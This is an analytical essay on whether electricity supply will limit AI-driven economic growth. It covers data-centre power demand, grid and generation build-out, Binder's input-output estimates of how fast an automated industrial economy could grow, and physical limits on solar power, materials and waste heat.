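Gas turbines respond too slowly to match sudden changes in AI chips' power use. When thousands of processors start a task together, demand can jump within a fraction of a second. One training site went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, whereas a small, quick-starting turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output. Batteries supply the difference while turbines ramp up. The IEA expects long-duration batteries at data centres to grow from about 5 GW to between 20 and 25 GW by 2030. Battery supply should not be a problem, since Razzouk (2026) reports in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* that the world added roughly 110 GW of battery storage in 2025.

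Nuclear power will take longer. In 2025, technology companies had plans to finance more than 20 GW of small modular reactors, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. By spring 2026 the contracted total was 45 GW, *The IEA Weighs in* reports. These reactors are much smaller than ordinary ones, and manufacturers hope to make their parts in factories. Many of the contracts are conditional. Amazon wants to buy 960 MW from twelve reactors that may not run until the mid-2030s, according to TechRadar. Builders worldwide started work on a little over 12 GW of reactors of all kinds in 2025, so 45 GW equals almost four years of construction starts at that rate. Restarting closed plants is quicker, but the three American plants now being revived total only about 2 GW.

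The cheapest new supply may come from using existing lines better. Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so most lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a flexible connection, a data centre joins the grid sooner and agrees to use less power, or run on its batteries and generators, during peak hours. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for connections. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, such agreements and better grid equipment could let up to 1,600 GW of them connect in the near term. Much of that total is wind, solar and storage projects, so these changes would speed up the connection of new supply as well as new demand.

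### How much is under construction

Developers have begun building only a small part of the on-site generation they plan. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that in spring 2026 they had proposed 70 GW and were building 5.6 GW, or 8%. The IEA found a higher share, about one-fifth, using satellite images, but it counted any project where land clearing had started. Both figures predate the jump in plans to 180 GW, so the share has since fallen unless construction grew as fast as the plans did.

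Some of the largest planned sites may never be built. Fermi America raised $746 million by selling shares to the public and proposed a 17 GW site near Amarillo, Texas. In April 2026 it had no tenant, no buildings and no chief executive, according to Energy Central. The purpose-built AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite are much further along, with about a third of their planned 50 GW already in place. Lists of announced gas plants are a better guide to developers' fear of waiting for the grid than to what they will build.

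### The American shortfall in 2035

卜 reports in *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量* that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need 194 GW in 2035 and the power system to fall about 19 GW short. The estimate already includes on-site gas and assumes that grid companies keep connecting data centres at their record yearly pace.

That record is 7.1 GW, which the article appears to misprint as 71 GW. Ten years at that rate would add 71 GW to the 31 GW that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2025, bringing grid supply to about 102 GW. On-site gas would then have to supply roughly 73 GW to meet all but 19 GW of the demand.

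Meeting 73 GW of demand would take 95 to 124 GW of generators, including the IEA's margin for spares. That is less than the 180 GW developers have planned, but at least three and a half times what the IEA expects worldwide by 2030. Most of these generators would have to start up between 2030 and 2035, when turbines ordered now arrive. If developers built only half of the generators needed, the shortfall would be about 55 GW.

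The forecast 19 GW shortage would reduce the growth in American data centres' power use by a tenth, but they would still use more than five times as much power in 2035 as in 2025.

Data centres' power demand has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by 2%, according to a report by the insurance broker Howden. TechRadar reported this as demand outstripping supply tenfold, which makes the shortage sound much worse than it is, because the figure compares growth rates, not amounts. Data centres used about 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% takes up about 1% of the grid, half of its yearly expansion. But if both rates held for ten years, data centres would absorb all the new capacity, leaving none for other users.

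### How fast countries have built before

Electricity systems have sometimes grown much faster than the American one is growing now. The table compares past growth with the growth in world supply that the spending scenarios would require in the 2030s. The scenario figures assume that demand outside data centres grows by 3% a year, as world demand has recently. The forecasts for 2026 come from the IEA, and the older figures are approximate.

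| Electricity system | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| United States, demand in 2026 | 2% | 35 years |
| World, demand in 2026 | 3.6% | 20 years |
| United States, capacity during the gas boom, 1999–2004 | 4% | 17 years |
| France, generation in the 1980s | 5% | 14 years |
| China, demand in 2026 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| China, generation 2000–2010 | 12% | 6 years |
| Scenario: 3% economic growth, 2% of output spent on computing | 3.2% | 22 years |
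| Scenario: 10% growth, 5% on computing | 4.5% | 16 years |
| Scenario: 30% growth, 2% on computing | 5.2% | 14 years |
| Scenario: 30% growth, 5% on computing | 8.1% | 9 years |

China tripled its electricity generation in ten years during the 2000s. It did so mainly with coal plants of a standard design, and the state could approve sites and power lines quickly. In the largest scenario, the whole world would have to expand generation at two-thirds of that pace.

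France shows how quickly one technology can spread. It ordered reactors in large batches after the 1973 oil shock, and planning and building them took most of the 1970s. Nuclear output then grew about fivefold in the 1980s, doubling about every four years. Much of the new output replaced oil and coal, so total generation grew by only 5% a year.

The American gas boom started faster. Power companies added almost 60 GW of gas plants in 2002 alone, roughly as much as the leading turbine makers can now produce for the whole world in a year. Demand was lower than expected, many of the plants stood idle, and several of their owners went bankrupt.

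China is again the fastest builder today, adding about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, an increase of almost 15%. Most of the new capacity was solar, which produces far less electricity per gigawatt than coal, so output rises more slowly than capacity.

Solar power now provides more than half of the growth in the world's electricity supply. The IEA forecasts that solar output will rise by around 600 TWh in both 2026 and 2027, about as much as in 2025, so the yearly increase has stopped growing, at least for now. Limited grid connections and low prices at midday, when every solar farm is producing, are more likely reasons than a shortage of panels, because factories can make well over 1,000 GW a year and the world installs roughly 600 GW.

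In the smallest scenario, data centres' electricity use rises by about 130 TWh a year in the 2030s, around a fifth of the current yearly increase in solar generation. With 30% growth and 2% of output spent on computing, it rises by 1,100 TWh a year, more than the current yearly increase in world electricity demand. In the largest scenario, it rises by an average of 2,900 TWh a year, nearly five times the increase in solar generation.

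Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next decade, compared with 5,000 GW over the last, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The agency forecasts that total electricity demand will rise by only about 10,000 TWh by 2035, less than one terawatt-hour for each new gigawatt. Solar panels work only in daylight, and many new plants replace old coal stations. Keeping those stations open would provide a large reserve in an emergency, but emissions would be much higher. In the agency's Lift-Off case, where data centres grow fastest, fossil fuels supply nearly half of the data centres' extra electricity to 2030.

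The scenario rows also leave out the energy a booming economy would use outside computing. Ten years of 30% annual economic growth would multiply world energy use by 2.9 if all the extra output were services, and by 17 if half of it were manufacturing. If electricity use grew in proportion, supply would have to grow by 11% to 33% a year. The low end is close to how fast China's supply grew in the 2000s. At the high end, world supply would double every two and a half years for a decade, and people have never built at anything like that rate on that scale.

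### Local opposition and electricity bills

Most of these delays would be shorter if everyone agreed to build, but many people who live near the sites object. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to data the IEA cites. At $40 billion per gigawatt, those projects total about 2.5 GW, a third of the most the American grid has connected in a year. The total would be higher if the $98 billion leaves out the chips. By July 2026, some local governments had reportedly imposed moratoria on large new data centres because of their energy use and environmental effects.

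Developers could avoid some of this friction by building in sparsely populated areas, but they mostly haven't. The IEA found that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. On-site gas plants add to the friction. According to TechRadar, some sites run rows of turbines as loud as an international airport, and neighbours have complained of illness.

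Electricity bills are the most far-reaching complaint about data centres, because people pay them whether or not they live near one. TechRadar cites predictions that power costs in some American states could rise by as much as 50% by 2030. However, Portfolio reports that the IEA's analyses have so far shown no clear relation between growth in data centres and electricity prices, and the average American wholesale price in the second quarter of 2026 was about the same as a year earlier.

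A data centre lowers everyone's bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the fixed costs, but raises them if the grid company has to build new lines and charges all its customers for them. Much of the growth so far has probably used spare capacity, since developers first went where power was available. As that capacity runs out, the past relation between demand and prices will become a poor guide to future prices. The cost of new lines and power stations also takes years to show up in bills.

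Political support for the building boom may shrink. TechRadar suggests that Democrats, who control both houses of Congress after the November 2026 elections, may obstruct the Trump administration's efforts to exempt polluting power plants from environmental rules. In China, senior officials including the president have warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects. But at least 37 American states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, so developers refused by one county can often find another that wants their project.

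### A ceiling or a delay

Some analysts treat power as a lasting limit on AI. The research firm Gartner warned in a June 2026 report, cited by TechRadar, that growing power demand could halt new data-centre construction by 2030. The shortfall BloombergNEF projects remains in 2035 even after years of building gas plants. On this view, permits and public consent determine how fast power supply can grow, and both become harder to get as data centres multiply. Manufacturers who remember the last gas boom will also hesitate to build factories for demand that might vanish.

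The IEA expects the physical constraints to ease after 2030, which fits a delay in growth better than a limit on it. There is plenty of money to relieve them. To meet the demand forecast for 2030, the world would have to raise yearly grid spending by about half from $400 billion, according to Infobae. That increase is little more than a quarter of what four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Energy will probably account for only about 20% of data-centre investment to 2030.

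However, higher spending increases power supply only slowly. Until factories expand, a company that pays more for a turbine gets it sooner by making another buyer wait. Gabbatiss reports that American data centres are already reducing the number of turbines available to other countries. Paying more also does little to shorten planning hearings.

Past building rates suggest that power supply would delay growth rather than cap it, both in scenarios of ordinary growth and in those of around 10% a year. Those scenarios need the world's electricity supply to grow by 3% to 5% a year through the 2030s, a rate that large countries have sustained for decades. The shortages of the late 2020s could still leave some regions years behind, and companies would then build where they can get permits faster. The case for a ceiling is much stronger at 30% growth, when factories and robots would add to the demand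 for power from data centres.

A five-year wait for a turbine matters more when growth is explosive. In five years, an economy growing 3% a year becomes 16% larger, while one growing 30% a year becomes 3.7 times as large. To keep up, utilities would have to order several times the power their customers need today, years before anyone could be sure the growth would come. Otherwise, a shortage of electricity would hold growth back until machines could build power stations and lines much faster than people do.

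## Input-output data: how fast an automated industry could copy itself

How fast machines could build power stations and power lines depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Governments already collect the statistics needed for a rough estimate.

### What the tables record

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Detailed tables take years to compile, so the latest American ones cover 2017. The entries are in dollars, but in tables with hundreds of industries they follow physical quantities, such as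 tonnes of steel, fairly closely.

Companion tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. Together these give the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which is the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. In symbols, the economy must satisfy

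$$x = Ax + Dx + g\,Kx$$

Here $x$ is the list of every industry's output. $Ax$ is what the industries use up in production, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $Kx$ is the total stock of equipment and buildings. $gKx$ is the new equipment and buildings needed each year to grow at rate $g$. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate.

### A two-industry example

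Suppose an economy makes only electricity and machines, and both industries use the machines as equipment. The machines lose 5% of their value a year.

| To produce $1 a year of | Equipment needed | Electricity used each year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $4.00 | None |
| Machines | $1.00 | $0.20 |

Making $1 of machines a year takes a factory worth $1 and $0.20 of electricity, which in turn takes power stations worth $0.80. The total is $1.80 of equipment. It loses $0.09 a year to wear, so $0.91 of the new machines add to the stock:

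$$g = \frac{0.91}{1.80} \approx 0.51$$

New machines immediately start making more machines, so growth compounds continuously. At a growth rate $g$ of 0.51 per year, the economy is 66% larger after a year and doubles in $0.693/g$, or about 1.4 years.

Power stations make up 44% of the equipment here, so the growth rate depends heavily on their cost. If they cost twice as much, the rate would fall to 0.33 and the economy would take about two years to double. If they cost nothing, it would double in nine months.

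Delays slow growth just as much. If power stations take five years to build, the economy must start building today for demand that will be $e^{5g}$ times as large, where $g$ is the annual growth rate. The growth rate then falls to 0.23, and doubling takes three years. The economy in this example devotes far more of its capital to power than a real one does, but the example shows how one slow industry can hold back the rest.

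### Binder's estimates for the American economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made the same calculation with 398 American industries in a 2026 series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He added two industries to replace human workers. One makes robots, each costing $30,000 and replacing four workers. The other runs data centres, where a $425,000 installation does the mental work of about 130 workers. He kept all other technology as it was in 2017.

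The table adds his assumptions one at a time. Round-the-clock use means the output that factories could reach in a wartime emergency, with time for maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Rate, plants used as today | Doubling time | Rate, round-the-clock use | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
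| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The lowest figure, 0.23, amounts to growth of 26% a year, slightly below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, and the others are all above it.

If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46 with round-the-clock use, and doubling takes a year and a half. Binder's later article says that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems too strong given that the rate falls by two-fifths. The cost of replacing labour adds less than a tenth of a year to the doubling time at his central estimate, and about 0.7 years when it is ten times higher. A rough extrapolation from his doubling times suggests that a hundredfold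 increase would add about seven years, leaving growth of around 9% a year. Restrepo's upper estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times what Binder assumes, so uncertainty about the brain could still overturn the result.

When the metal content of ore halves, miners must process twice as much rock. Binder expects copper and nickel mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, but even with smaller increases for other metals, this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil and gas are a bigger problem. If extracting them took ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.41. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

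For construction, he assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive gradually during a building project, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With a two-year average wait for buildings and none for equipment, the rate would be 0.49 instead of 0.79.

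The last row of the table depends on how much people save. The equation that links interest rates to growth gives this directly if the return on machines, $r$, takes the place of the interest rate:

$$g = \frac{r-\rho}{\gamma}$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1.5 and $\rho$ to 10% reproduces Binder's results. When $r$ is 0.59, people reinvest about 55% of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment. Growth of 30% a year would require reinvesting about 45%. The world now invests only a quarter of its output, and much of that just replaces old equipment.

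Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result is not peculiar to American industry.

### Energy industries take longest to pay back

The same tables give each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to produce as much of its own product as was used to make that equipment, including by suppliers. In the two-industry example, a power station that produces $1 of electricity a year needs $4 of machines, which take $0.80 of electricity to make, so its payback time is 0.8 years. No economy can grow faster than one divided by the payback time of any industry it needs.

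The figures below assume round-the-clock use and leave out offices and other things that industry needs only because it employs people. The solar column assumes that electricity from large solar farms replaces fossil fuels.

| Industry | Payback time, present energy sources | Payback time, solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
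| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Energy industries have the longest payback times in both cases, but solar power makes the gap enormous. It also changes the maximum growth rate of the whole economy:

| Energy supply | Maximum rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fossil fuels, as now | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Solar electricity only | 0.48 | 17 months |
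| Free energy | 1.5 | 5.5 months |

With fossil fuels, energy is only one constraint among many, since making it free would raise the maximum growth rate by less than a third. With today's solar technology, energy largely determines how fast the economy can grow. These maximum rates ignore delays and assume that people reinvest everything. If people instead consume much of the output, the saving equation gives a rate of about 0.25 for the solar case, or growth of 29% a year, which is close to the explosive threshold. Much lighter solar panels could raise that figure.

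### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy made up mostly of heavy industry. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery accounts for 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States now, and construction for 19.5%, compared with 4.7%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. In Binder's model, a single planner chooses investment in 71 industries, starting on the day machines can do every job, and cannot let anyone's consumption fall.

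Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Utilities (electricity, gas and water) are the slowest to expand among the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and each extra unit of output takes a lot of equipment.

| Utilities output | Plants used as today | Round-the-clock use | Round-the-clock use, half of GDP invested, half-year delays |
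|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Four times today's level | 6.2 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

If people invested only 30% of GDP and delays averaged a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because most of today's capital is housing and other things that factories can't use. Robots are not the main constraint in this model. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

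The starting point is artificial. The first doubling could take longer because investors might hesitate and builders would need time to learn automated construction. But companies would probably have expanded their machinery and power supply before full automation arrived, as they are already doing for data centres.

### Old methods and cheaper machines

Companies chose their 2017 production methods to suit expensive labour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be with methods suited to cheap machine labour. The safest change, dropping offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, brings the growth rate to 0.88 if builders match the fastest construction times on record and face no regulatory delay.

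In an economy that doubles every year, a cheaper machine that wears out sooner is also a better investment than one that lasts 30 years, because the longer-lived machine will be a negligible part of the capital stock by the time it is old. Older production methods could similarly speed up growth because they need less equipment. Since 1947, American industry has mostly saved labour by adding machinery, which has more than halved its von Neumann rate with free labour. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers but less equipment per tonne, which would be worthwhile once robots cost a small fraction of a human wage.

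Binder had the model use the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable products, drawing on input-output tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. After combining several such changes, his central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is much less sure of the savings from short-lived equipment than of those from empty offices. He also did not recalculate how depletion of oil and other resources would affect these mixtures of methods, and the solar results suggest that giving up fossil fuels would lower the range substantially.

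Delays hurt more at these speeds. In an economy with one industry, if $a$ is the rate without delay and $\tau$ is the delay in years, the growth rate satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

A one-year construction delay lowers a growth rate of 0.79 per year to 0.49, and a rate of 2 to 0.85. Faster factories therefore bring ever smaller gains unless construction also speeds up.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

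Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it as a rough note and says it has limited confidence in the work. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to pass through three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person advice. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive, firms could be run three times as well, and the number of manual workers could double as office staff moved into manual jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

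A tenfold gain in the first stage looks too high. Binder found that an American factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets only about 50% more output from its inputs than the average one, and that better management and similar changes could close roughly a third of the gap. Doubling the number of manual workers would not double output unless equipment doubled too. If the gain were much smaller, electricity demand would also rise much less before robots arrived.

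Robot factories take over in the second stage. American manufacturers produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock work and better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. In a reply to a reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of them acknowledges that this assumes people reinvest all output. If they kept reinvesting about 20%, as they do now, doubling the capital would take five times as long.

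The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of these machines might double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Rats are evidence that complex things can reproduce quickly, but not that anyone could build an economy from such things, so the analogy is too weak to support an estimate of electricity demand.

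### Objections

Some readers of Binder's series expect chip factories to be the main limit on growth because advanced chips depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start building chip factories early and build more of them. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the two-year wait for a new chip factory makes chips effectively about 3.3 times as costly, which is less than the tenfold increase he tested.

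This answers the objection for an economy already growing at full speed, but less well for the first few years. Binder gives each detailed industry the average capital needs of its broader group, so chip factories are treated like ordinary electronics factories, which need far less equipment. The 71-industry model of the transition is even coarser. He says he has not studied the problem in detail.

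Growth also depends on demand for the output, including the machines that build other machines. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. Consumer demand could therefore sustain growth of 30% a year for about nine years. After that, owners would need another reason to keep building. Competition between countries could be one, because after two years a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of a rival that started equal and reinvested half.

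Binder's figures for solar power include four hours of batteries. A reader objected that this is nowhere near enough to run factories reliably, and Binder agreed. The cost of adding enough depends on whether the four hours are measured at the panels' peak output or at average demand. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their peak output on average, so four hours at peak output would cover about sixteen hours of average demand, enough for most nights but not for a cloudy week. If the four hours are at average demand, factories that work all night would need several times as many batteries. They could shut down after dark instead, but they would lose much of the gain from round-the-clock use.

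Full automation is a stronger assumption than any of these, because the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasise could slow growth for a long time. Binder answers that if people did only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That matches the ceiling formula when tasks cannot replace one another at all, and it assumes that displaced workers can do whatever work remains. A twentyfold increase would still be enough to greatly increase electricity demand.

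The planner is the hardest assumption to accept as a forecast. Real investors would not know that full automation had arrived, would disagree about what to build, and would wait for permits. GATE's planner, which also invested optimally, spent about sixty times as much as real companies. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, argues that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

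### Electricity demand at these rates

If world electricity supply followed Binder's path for American utilities, with half of GDP invested and half-year delays, it would rise from 32,000 TWh to about 65,000 TWh in 4.3 years and 130,000 TWh in 6.6 years. The first doubling would require growth of about 17% a year, compared with 12% in China during the 2000s, and the second would require about 35%. During the first doubling, the world would have to add about 7,500 TWh a year, more than twelve times the current yearly increase in solar output.

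Almost all the new electricity would go to steel mills, factories, robots and other industrial users, and very little to data centres. Data centres account for 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy and spend 3.8% of their revenue on electricity, so their power purchases would equal about 0.02% of total output. Utilities' sales already equal more than 1% of American output. Data centres would need a larger share if each worker's job took ten times as much computing, or if people also used AI for research and entertainment, which the calculation leaves out. But forecasts that count only data centres would miss most of the demand from an industrial explosion.

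These figures leave out most of the delays that now hold back power projects. Binder excludes waiting lists for turbines and transformers because they reflect a shortage of factories, which a growing economy can build. That is reasonable for equipment, but having more robots would not speed up permits for power lines. In his fastest cases, he assumes that regulatory delays disappear. If permits and public opposition instead held the growth of electricity supply to 12% a year, the first doubling would take about six years, and the second would take another six instead of a little over two.

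## Physical calculations: sunlight, materials and heat

Binder's growth estimates so far assume existing kinds of power station. With these, an automated economy running on solar power could grow less than half as fast as one burning fossil fuels. Engineers could probably design much better solar equipment, and physics gives some idea of how much better. Physics also sets rough limits on how large a power supply the Earth could support, which would start to matter if fast growth lasted for decades.

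### Why energy payback limits growth

The payback limit from the input-output tables also applies to energy alone. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make, including the mining and smelting of its materials, and yields 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days. Even if people used all the panels' output to make more panels, the stock could grow by at most a tenth each day.

Panels also have to power everything else, and they wear out. If they have a payback time of $T$ years and last $L$ years, growth at rate $g$ uses up this share of their output:

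$$T\left(g + \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

Today's silicon panels at large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and they last about 25 years. Expanding solar capacity by 30% a year (a continuous rate of 0.26) would therefore take about 30% of the panels' electricity to build new ones. If panels generated the energy used to make them in ten days and lasted one year, the same growth would take under 4%.

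### A solar grid designed for one year

Binder estimated how short the payback time of a solar power system could become if engineers designed all of it for rapid copying. The payback time depends on how many kilograms of material each part needs and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so most of the savings have to come from using less material.

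Conventional solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Binder's panel, which only has to last a year, is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The film has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick and captures a different part of the spectrum. At a sunny site the film would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 MJ of energy, or 0.10 MJ per watt of average output.

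Copper cables and converters would collect the power, and aluminium lines would carry it to users. Iron-air batteries would supply power at night. They charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. They lose nearly half of the energy, but iron ore is so cheap that this hardly matters.

The table gives the energy needed to build each part, in MJ per watt of average output. The last column also accounts for the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in making and assembling everything.

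| Design | Panels | Cables, converters and lines | Batteries | Total | Energy payback | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 0.10 | 0.05 | | 0.15 | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, batteries | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 0.11 | 0.95 | | 1.06 | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, batteries | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 10.4 days | 16 days |

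When solar power is transmitted over a distance of 1,000 km, batteries save more energy than they require. Without them, the transmission line must be sized for the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal.

Factories lengthen the payback time because a fast-growing economy has mostly new ones. A smelter that runs for thirty years spreads the energy of its construction over a huge amount of metal, but one that started last month has made very little. The effective payback time therefore rises with the growth rate:

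$$T = T_0 + g\,T_1, \qquad g = \frac{1}{T}$$

For the last design in the table, $T_0$ is 10.4 days and $T_1$ is 154 square days. Solving the two equations gives a payback time of about 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 days with delays. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the doubling time without delays would be 32 days.

If the power supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow several millionfold in a year, so something else would stop it long before then. Binder suspects the limit would be robots and chips, which need much longer supply chains than plastic film. Doubling every 16 days is an upper limit on the growth rate of one industry. The more useful result for the 2030s and 2040s is that energy payback need not prevent the whole economy from growing by 30% or even 100% a year.

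### What the design takes for granted

Nobody yet makes perovskite double-layer cells on a large scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for the finished film, the top of the range he expects after losses. Water destroys perovskites, so thin barriers must keep moisture out of the film for a full year. Durability is also a concern for the battery, because researchers have run its main catalyst for only hundreds of hours. This matters less, since a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

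The design also assumes that there are enough robots to mine, build and install around the clock, and that smelters built to last a single year work as well as permanent ones. Binder drew up many of the factory designs with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and none has been built. When he tested longer shipping delays, the doubling time stayed under about a month even with twelve days lost at every link in the supply chain, but he again left out permits.

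Cloudy weather is another weak point in Binder's calculation. The energy figures imply about twelve hours of storage, enough for a normal night. Three days of storage would roughly double the payback time, to about 20 days. That is still very short, so the physical argument holds, but the grid would need about six times as many batteries.

### Materials and land

The table shows how many millions of tonnes of four scarce elements Binder's system would need and how much land its panels would cover. A petawatt (PW) is 1,000 TW, and people now use about 18 TW of energy in all forms. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably extract today.

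| | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Land (million km²) | 0.45 | 2.5 | 25 | 150, all there is | |

Caesium would run short at about 60 TW and iodine at about 70 TW. Neither shortage looks like a firm limit, because engineers could probably design a cell without caesium and seawater contains enormous amounts of iodine. Tin reserves would last until nearly 500 TW.

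Copper is harder to avoid. By Binder's figures, reserves would run out at about 1.1 PW, and all known resources, including deposits too poor to mine today, at about 1.7 PW. Panels would then cover less than a third of the land, although Binder writes that copper would run short only once they covered most of it. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, though the cables would have to be thicker.

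These totals are for building the system once, but the system lasts only a year. Without recycling, an 18 TW system would use 16 million tonnes of copper every year, roughly two-thirds of what the world's mines now produce. A 100 TW system would exhaust the world's copper reserves in eleven years. Any economy that kept such a system running for long would have to recycle nearly all of the metal in it.

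Land is a looser limit. The areas in the table assume sunny sites and leave out losses in batteries and long power lines, which would require about 50% more panels. With those losses included, 1 TW of steady power for AI would need about 38,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Switzerland. A petawatt would need a quarter of the world's land, including much of the current farmland.

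### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface covers $5.1\times10^{14}$ square metres, so a petawatt of added heat comes to

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{W}}{5.1\times10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 2\ \text{W/m}^2$$

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the heat from today's energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would trap a little under 4. A petawatt of heat is about 2 watts per square metre, so it would have about half the warming effect of that doubling. Climate scientists' central estimate for a doubling is about 3°C, which suggests about 1.5°C for a petawatt. Balbi and Lingam's simpler formula, which omits feedbacks such as extra water vapour, gives about 0.6°C. Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat stops warming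 the planet soon after people switch off the machines.

The amount of heat depends on the source of the electricity. A nuclear reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest at the plant. The electricity then becomes heat where people use it, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Gas and coal plants also release heat from fuel, but they are somewhat more efficient and emit carbon dioxide as well.

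Sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. Solar panels add heat only because they are dark and absorb light that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflects a share $A$ of the light, the panels reflect $A_s$, and the system turns a share $\eta$ of the light into electricity, the heat added per watt of electricity is

$$\frac{A - A_s}{\eta}$$

In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight add heat equal to 30% of the power they generate. Real panels add more heat because they need more area for the same power. The table assumes panels that reflect 10% of the light and deliver 20% as electricity, as Binder's film would.

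| Source of 1 PW of electricity | Heat added per watt of electricity | Heat per square metre of the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on ground that reflects 20% | 0.5 W | 1.0 W |
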